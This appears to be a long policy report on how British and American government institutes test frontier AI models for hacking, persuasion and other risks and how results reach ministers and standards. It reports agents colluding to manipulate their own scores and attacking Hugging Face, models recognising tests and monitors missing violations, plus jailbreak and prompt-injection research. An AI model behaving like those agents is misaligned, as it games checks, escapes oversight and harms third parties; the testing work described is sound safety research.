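Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. A later account gives GPT-5.5 three successes, but the difference hardly matters with so few runs. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones six times and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

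By then the institute needed a harder test. A range with a planted route shows whether a model can find a weakness that somebody put there, but a sceptic could fairly say that real networks are harder to attack. The institute therefore built Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether a model can find its own way through a company network that has no planted route and whose design security experts have reviewed. The institute worked with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that building it took five months.

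In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
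| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

A fault in the institute's infrastructure cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model. If an agent had caused the crash, leaving the run out would have made the model look more reliable than it was.

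GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared making a test with passing it, by setting those five hours against the five months of building. Nobody has published how long a team of human attackers would need. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, so its engineers must have run several copies of the network at once.

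The models had a goal but no human help, internet access or login details for the company's systems. The institute was most struck that they formed theories about the defences, tested those theories with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Some conditions favoured the models. The models' safeguards were off, and although the network had automatic protections, nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the software had no security updates from September 2026 or later, and that the builders had disabled one of Windows' protections because it did not work properly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real employees. Thesis9 notes that this could help an attacker, who has less to search, or hinder one, who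 has fewer ways in.

The engineers had also misconfigured part of the network, which gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to gain on their own. The models therefore started like an intruder who already had a foothold, so the results are much stronger evidence that they can take over a network from the inside than that they can break in from outside. The error affects the comparison between models less, because all three attacked the same misconfigured network. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

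This result is serious for an official worried about a beginner who gives an agent a target and leaves it alone, but it has gaps. It shows that a model without safeguards could start from a foothold and take over a small, carefully built network, with nobody defending it, for less than $200. Thesis9 reports that the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The test can't show whether human defenders would have noticed and stopped the attack during those 15 hours. If a model solves a range every time, engineers can use that range to measure the next model only by counting hours and dollars.

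### When the test needs people

Some risks can't be tested with a task that has a clear marker of success, such as the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise. To measure whether AI could manipulate voters, engineers have to test whether real people change their minds. UK AISI's persuasion experiments are the largest tests of this kind by a government AI safety body.

In the first big study, published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 participants in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The study mainly compared ways of making an AI persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of information. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also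 tended to make them less accurate.

That study could not show whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The researchers came mainly from UK AISI and the University of Oxford. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

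The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them to prepare. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. These steps applied elicitation to people. Without them, the AI might have won only because the humans weren't trying.

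| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

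The last two leads in this table, which suggest that coaching barely helped, are not quite comparable because the first of the two pools results from several experiments. When the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately in each experiment, its lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

These comparisons have the same statistical problem as repeated runs of one task. Only 19 canvassers held the 975 conversations about politics, so one gifted canvasser could raise the whole group's average. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model that allows for differences between persuaders and between the people they talked to. They also estimated each persuader's effect individually, and none of the humans beat the AI's average.

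Much of this work needed software that no existing harness could provide. The engineers needed a platform that could randomly pair strangers with a person or an AI in real time and carry their messages. For the coaching, they built a tool that let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their past conversations had changed the listener's view. Debaters could also see what the AI would have said in their place at any point in an old conversation.

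The team's most informative engineering work was building a deliberately limited version of the AI. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the normal AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The limited version waited about as long as a debater, wrote replies of similar length, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the normal AI. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the shift in opinion.

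This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depends on writing a lot very quickly. It is weaker evidence about the role of the claims themselves, because slowing the AI also changed other things, such as how much people enjoyed the conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which suggests that a persuader can gain by adding claims, true or not.

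Opinion ratings don't measure behaviour directly, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

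The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among 2,782 people from the first three experiments, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

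The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to talk to a stranger, and few voters would give a political chatbot 14 minutes. Even a well-run test may therefore be a poor predictor of real harm. The follow-up may be as useful to a minister as the main result, because it suggests that a single conversation poses a modest danger and that much depends on how often people have such conversations.

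## How do test results reach companies and ministers?

UK AISI passes its findings to developers, who can change a model or delay its release, and to ministers, who can change policy, spend money or lobby other governments. The institute can only advise them, so much of its influence depends on who hears about a result, how early, and in how much detail.

### What companies share with the testers

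Companies have published few details of their voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but the institute and some developers have described the access its testers get. The institute says its work with the companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". It has a separate agreement with Google DeepMind for joint research.

Testers usually need more than the product customers will use. The AI Security Institute runs its hacking tests with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. Testers who attack safeguards also need to know how those safeguards work. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute's red team early versions of its protections against biological misuse and the internal rules behind them. The red team could also read the reasoning of the model monitoring for dangerous requests,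 so they could see why it had missed a successful attack.

Companies also withhold a lot, including their models' weights and details of their training data and methods. "Privileged access" to development approaches is presumably well short of full access. This limits what the tests can show. If engineers don't know what text a company used to train a model, they can't rule out that the model has already seen the answers to their questions. And if they don't know what behaviour the company rewarded, they may notice that a model cheats but be unable to explain why.

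### From a finding to a fix

Findings are most useful to developers when their own engineers can reproduce them. When testers find a way past a safeguard, they send the company a report with a working example. The company makes a change, and the testers try again. This can happen several times before a release and continue afterwards.

According to OpenAI, staff at the American centre, then called CAISI, found two security flaws in July 2025 while testing ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections stood in the way. By combining them with a trick that hijacked the agent itself, the testers could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

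Anthropic described a bigger change that September. British and American government testers had attacked the filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. Among other things, they found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters did not recognise them. Anthropic said one of the findings led it to restructure the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

Both accounts come from the companies, which have more reason to publicise flaws they fixed than flaws they chose not to fix. The fixes were also a fairly small burden. Delaying a release is a much larger one, and there is no equally clear public case of a company doing so because of a government test. Developers do sometimes delay releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections.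 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if its safety and security progress did not satisfy the company by January, so Anthropic kept control of both the decision and the standard for making it.

British ministers tend to emphasise the institute's early access to models. One told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was among a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and that it had used this access to identify risks in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is an achievement for a body with no power to demand a model, but early access alone doesn't show that a developer changed anything.

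### The access dispute of September 2026

Three months later, Anthropic did not give the institute its newest model, Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The opposition politician Ed Davey raised the matter in Parliament. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports his reply and one from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the previous week.

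The institute then faced a second obstacle. By 25 September, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The disagreement seems to have been short. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In November the institute's engineers tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range.

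A few weeks can easily cover the whole period between finishing a model and releasing it, when a finding is most useful. The dispute also showed that a company's goodwill may not be enough, because the British testers depend on American companies that an American president can pressure at any time.

Outsiders know even less about how the American government handles its own reviews. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes a largely secret framework for judging which frontier models companies can release. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued to get them. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, thought the public could learn very little from them. If the framework works as he describes, American test results may have more influence on releases than British ones, but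 outsiders have no good way to check this.

### How ministers hear about results

Much of what ministers learn from the institute comes from short briefings by its strategy and policy staff. The public rarely sees these briefings, but the institute also publishes reports. The most useful for a minister is probably the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models.

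A report on trends can correct the impression left by a single result. The institute's testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had examined. A minister who heard only that might decide that safeguards were a waste of effort. But the report also compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. The experts still succeeded, but safeguards had made the job take about 40 times as long, which could be enough to put off a less skilled or less patient attacker.

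Ministers sometimes also cite individual tests. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters in April 2026 that the institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos had made many other countries want to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, and would publish advice on how to evaluate models.

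Kendall and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, had also written to business leaders on 15 April. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they warned that new models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. The institute's engineers had been measuring very similar abilities. But ministers also get advice on hacking from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so the timing does not prove that the warning came from the institute's tests.

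Members of Parliament who are not ministers can find the institute harder to reach. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). He wrote that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting, and that the institute had then suggested a date when Parliament was not sitting. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, which is not the institute's main subject, but MPs can hardly question ministers about test results if they can't talk to the people who run the tests.

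### Jade Leung's two posts

A prime minister can also hear about results from someone who helps run the tests. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, first under Keir Starmer and then under Burnham. She had previously led the governance team at OpenAI. In an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she said she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with governments.

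Because Leung held both posts, she could take test results directly to the prime minister. If a result looked alarming but rested on ten runs, she could explain that herself instead of relying on someone else to summarise her caveats. She could also tell the technical teams what Downing Street was about to decide, so that they could run relevant tests in time.

The arrangement had drawbacks too. Anyone who runs a testing programme is likely to believe that its tests matter, and a prime minister who gets advice mainly from that person may not hear the case against the tests, or against giving the institute more money. Leung's work as adviser also went far beyond safety. Narayan credited her with securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. So she was helping to promote the industry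 while her colleagues looked for faults in its products. That doesn't mean her advice was biased, but the prime minister needed other sources of advice.

Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair, a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (a separate body from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute), and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She can still carry advice between the institute and the rest of government, but she no longer runs the institute's technical work or advises the prime minister full-time. The government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course".

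### The letter of 29 November

Two months later, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham their advice in a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026. De Zoete had been Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI.

The letter's main subject was AI that helps to build better AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains a possible feedback loop in which more capable models do more research, which in turn produces more capable models. If the process no longer needed people, it would be "recursive self-improvement". The directors wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". They concluded that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

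ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary, gives the fullest summary of the evidence in the letter. The table shows some of the main figures and where they came from.

| Subject | Figure in the letter | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that OpenAI staff give to agents | Nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for each day a researcher works, up from half a day at the start of 2026 | OpenAI |
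| Research and development at Anthropic that AI leads, with people supervising | 26%, up from less than 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Pace of improvement | About twice as fast as before | METR, an independent evaluator, using internal company data |
| Human checks on Anthropic's agents | People read about 50 of every 100,000 transcripts that an automatic monitor flags | Anthropic's internal platform |
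| Awareness of being tested | GPT-6.2 Astra recognised a test in 85% of runs | UK AISI |

The first three figures are the main evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and none of them came from the institute's tests. Companies know best how their researchers work, but they also choose what to count. A day of agent work may be worth much less than a day of human work, and "leading" a project could mean many things. METR's estimate is a useful check because METR is independent, though the estimate still depended on what a company let METR see. The directors judged which of these figures to trust, which is also technical work, but they could not repeat the measurements in their own laboratory.

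The institute's engineers contributed more directly to the evidence about oversight. They had tried to disguise their tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra recognised them in 85 per cent of runs. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, so good behaviour in the other 15 per cent may be more informative. The letter also covered attempts to use one model to supervise another. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19 per cent of known violations. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51 per cent, perhaps because the explanations made the bad behaviour sound reasonable.

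The directors had a real incident to support these results. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other worked together for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor.

The directors also warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before government testers or the public get access. By the time of a pre-deployment test, the model may already have helped build its successor. This is a weakness in the voluntary agreements, which focus on a model's release even though some of the risk arises earlier.

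The directors described themselves as "highly uncertain" about their conclusion that capabilities could outrun control. They were more certain that today's safety methods had significant limitations, and said there was no reliable evidence that these methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The AI Security Institute also notes in its primer that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Despite the rise from 1 to 26 per cent in nine months, the last few tasks that need people could be the hardest to automate.

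### What Burnham announced the next day

On Monday 30 November, Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, and he read its conclusion to the committee, including the words "highly uncertain", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. He added that the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

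The caveat soon disappeared. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's announcement of the same day, Burnham says that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The announcement says elsewhere that this "could" be happening, but it omits the directors' phrase about their uncertainty. ai-monitor went further and told its readers that the letter exposed the illusion that people control AI. Readers who saw only the later versions would have thought the institute much more confident than it was.

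Burnham made four main announcements:

- He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, to pursue its benefits and manage its risks.
- Britain would seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.
- UK AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.
- The institute would offer independent evaluations to AI companies and make its expertise available to other countries.

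A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can take decisions for the whole government. If the committee meets regularly, it could give the institute's findings a fixed place on ministers' agendas, which might matter more in the long run than a single letter. The announcement did not say whether the institute's staff would attend.

The Manchester Compact has four proposed principles. People should be able to direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, the public should be able to trust that AI does good, and criminals should be kept from using it dangerously. Governments could sign up to these principles without agreeing on who the independent experts are or what they may see, so the compact's value will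 depend on the details.

The institute has about two weeks to supply some of those details before the Miami summit, scheduled for mid-December. It can build on the technical guidance it published in October on gaps in the evaluation of frontier models, which *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes. The compact has a longer timetable. Burnham will host the G20 leaders in Manchester in November 2027, though he told the committee that the world couldn't wait until then to act. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that the timetable could change dramatically, given how eventful Burnham's first four months in office had been.

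### Did the letter change policy?

Burnham clearly used the letter, but it is harder to show that the letter changed his mind. He did come to treat AI as more urgent during 2026. According to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, shortly before Burnham took office, he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Burnham later told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July.

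Much of that change came before the letter. By early September, Burnham had given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table. The October Budget promised more money for testing and cyber defence. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter's date, Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days.

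Burnham would have had to say something about AI that Monday even if the directors had never written to him. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not finished their work. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

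The dates also make it unlikely that the letter started the process. Officials could hardly have designed a Cabinet committee and an international agreement with four principles between Sunday and Monday afternoon. They had probably been working on both for some time, perhaps with the institute's help. The Prime Minister's Office attributes Burnham's view to his conversations with the institute and company leaders "over recent days". The letter may therefore repeat advice he had already heard, in a form he could show to MPs and the public.

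The content of the announcements gives a better idea of where each measure came from. Burnham ordered an investigation into the attack on the benefits system, a review of every department's cyber defences and an amendment to a bill on cyber security. These are normal responses to an attack, and he could have ordered them without a letter about self-improving AI. The proposal that independent experts should check how companies manage the risks of developing AI is harder to explain by the attack alone. It fits the directors' evidence much better, particularly their warning about models that companies use for months before outsiders can test them. The proposal is the best sign that the institute's advice shaped the policy, although Amodei or Hassabis could have suggested it on the Saturday.

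## How do test results become standards, purchasing rules and law?

A test result isn't binding by itself, but it gains force when other testers adopt the method behind it, when a government refuses to buy products that do badly on the test, or when a law lets officials act on it. American engineers work mostly on standards and purchasing. In the EU, a regulator has been able to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026.

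### The seventeen taskings

Much of CAISI's agenda comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The plan has more than 90 actions and names NIST in over 25 of them, according to a March 2026 NIST briefing. NIST says on its careers page that the centre received 17 tasks. They cover measurement science, coordination between agencies, voluntary standards, security research, national security tests and international competition.

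Several of the plan's instructions require engineering work. The centre has to build and maintain tests of national security risks, and publish guidelines that help other agencies run their own tests. It also studies Chinese frontier models and checks whether they repeat the Communist Party's talking points. Other instructions involve more of NIST, including those to help write security standards for AI data centres and to measure how much AI raises productivity in fields such as healthcare and agriculture.

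These taskings mainly determine which questions the engineers spend their time on, and who is waiting for the answers.

### From a test to a guideline

CAISI's Partnerships team writes the guidelines. NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), a job notice for the team, requires experience in evaluating or researching AI models and in drafting technical reports. The person hired drafts guidelines, manages working groups, combines outsiders' comments, settles technical disputes and works with the organisations that write formal standards.

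The clearest example of the team's process is NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can run and mark. The centre published a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments for 60 days. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The guide is mainly for technical staff at companies and independent testing organisations, but buyers can use it to judge a seller's evidence. The centre based it partly on its own experience of testing frontier models.

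Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on how reliably agents work. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the attempt to make tests more valid and reproducible and asked NIST to expand it. The centre did not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders will struggle to tell whose arguments changed the text.

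NIST AI 800-3 is a statistical document written for people who buy AI as well as people who test it. It applies generalised linear mixed models, which can separate differences between AI models from differences between questions. In a trial on 22 models and three benchmarks, this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual techniques.

Guidelines on agent security were taking longer and had not appeared by March 2026, although the centre had already received about 400 responses to its request for advice. Meanwhile, its engineers had been measuring how easily an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. They built an imitation office system, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and wrote software that searches for better attacks by repeatedly modifying the most successful ones.

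They found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. For example, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in the centre's tests, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). When the software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. If a guideline required testing against only the known attacks, GLM-5.2 would get a perfect score.

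A NIST guideline is not yet a formal standard. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from CAISI, has been preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it can develop with outsiders and submit to standards organisations. By March it had published outlines on testing AI and on documenting models and datasets. Like the guidelines, the finished standards are voluntary unless a customer writes them into a contract or a legislature writes them into law.

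NIST has also started a testing programme, AITE, that keeps its test data secret from developers so that their models can't learn the answers in advance. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the first tests are for models that handle both images and text. Keeping the data secret makes cheating difficult even for companies that choose not to follow a voluntary guideline on avoiding leaked answers.

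### What the institutes test together

A shared standard is less useful to governments if their engineers apply it differently. The international network of AI safety institutes has tried to find these differences by having members run the same tests. In the first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean engineers tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises tested models in ten languages and then AI agents. The main purpose was to improve the testing methods, because small choices, such as how to translate a question or set up a tool, can change a score.

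The British and American institutes have gone further by jointly testing models before deployment, which requires a developer to trust both governments. The network can run larger exercises on open-weight models without negotiating with developers.

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has a best-practice document dated July (NAAIMES, 2026). It does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, red-teaming or agents, and it refers readers who want to test agents to NIST AI 800-2 and other guides. These exclusions include many of the hardest subjects. Agreeing on how to run a benchmark is useful, but ministers from two countries could still get the same score and very different advice about what it means.

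### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The American centre, then called CAISI, began testing Chinese models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre's first report on DeepSeek, found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The results for later models were more mixed.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the model mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier.

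To turn nine scores into a number of months, the engineers used a method from school testing called item response theory. They treated each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)).

The engineers estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from a table of results, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. They then converted ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

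V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results, which used different benchmarks, suggested a gap of only about two months. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on public science and mathematics tests, but on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unpublished reasoning puzzles, it scored 46 per cent, compared with 63 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so its estimate is more convincing than one from a developer that could pick which tests to report. But "eight months behind" is an average over five subjects, so someone who cares only about hacking, or who would give mathematics less weight, could reasonably get a different number.

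The centre finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It compared the model with others, including GPT-5.5, V4 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
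| CTF-Archive | Solve hard capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a software tool in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

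Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which is only four months older. The Chinese models are closest to the American ones on science questions and furthest behind on long programming and hacking tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

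For these comparisons, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, then reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had installed them properly. To test the abilities of the newest American models, it used versions that lacked the outer layer of safeguards and weren't available to ordinary customers.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to build a working attack. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 can also remove its refusals.

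### The British estimate

Britain's engineers studied the same two Chinese models but tested only their hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates, from two kinds of test, that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 performed similarly at all four levels of difficulty, though only eight tasks were at the expert level.

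The gap was larger on the simulated networks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5. The institute trusts these results less because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model that stops halfway through an attack might lack a particular hacking skill or lose track of a long plan.

CAISI and UK AISI used different hacking tasks, but both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure for shorter tasks fairly credible. CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro doesn't contradict UK AISI's five-month estimate, because CAISI's also covers science, mathematics and reasoning. An official could quote either estimate accurately, but the two would leave very different impressions.

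The British engineers describe the gap as time to prepare. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before an open model with similar abilities appears without the same protections. Four months is short for a hospital or bank that takes a year to replace old software. The real gap may be slightly shorter, since the institute made no special effort to improve the open models' performance. The institute also warns against assuming that open models will catch up as quickly after the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

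V4 Pro's low cost adds to the problem. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for each one with Opus 4.5.

### Which models should the government buy?

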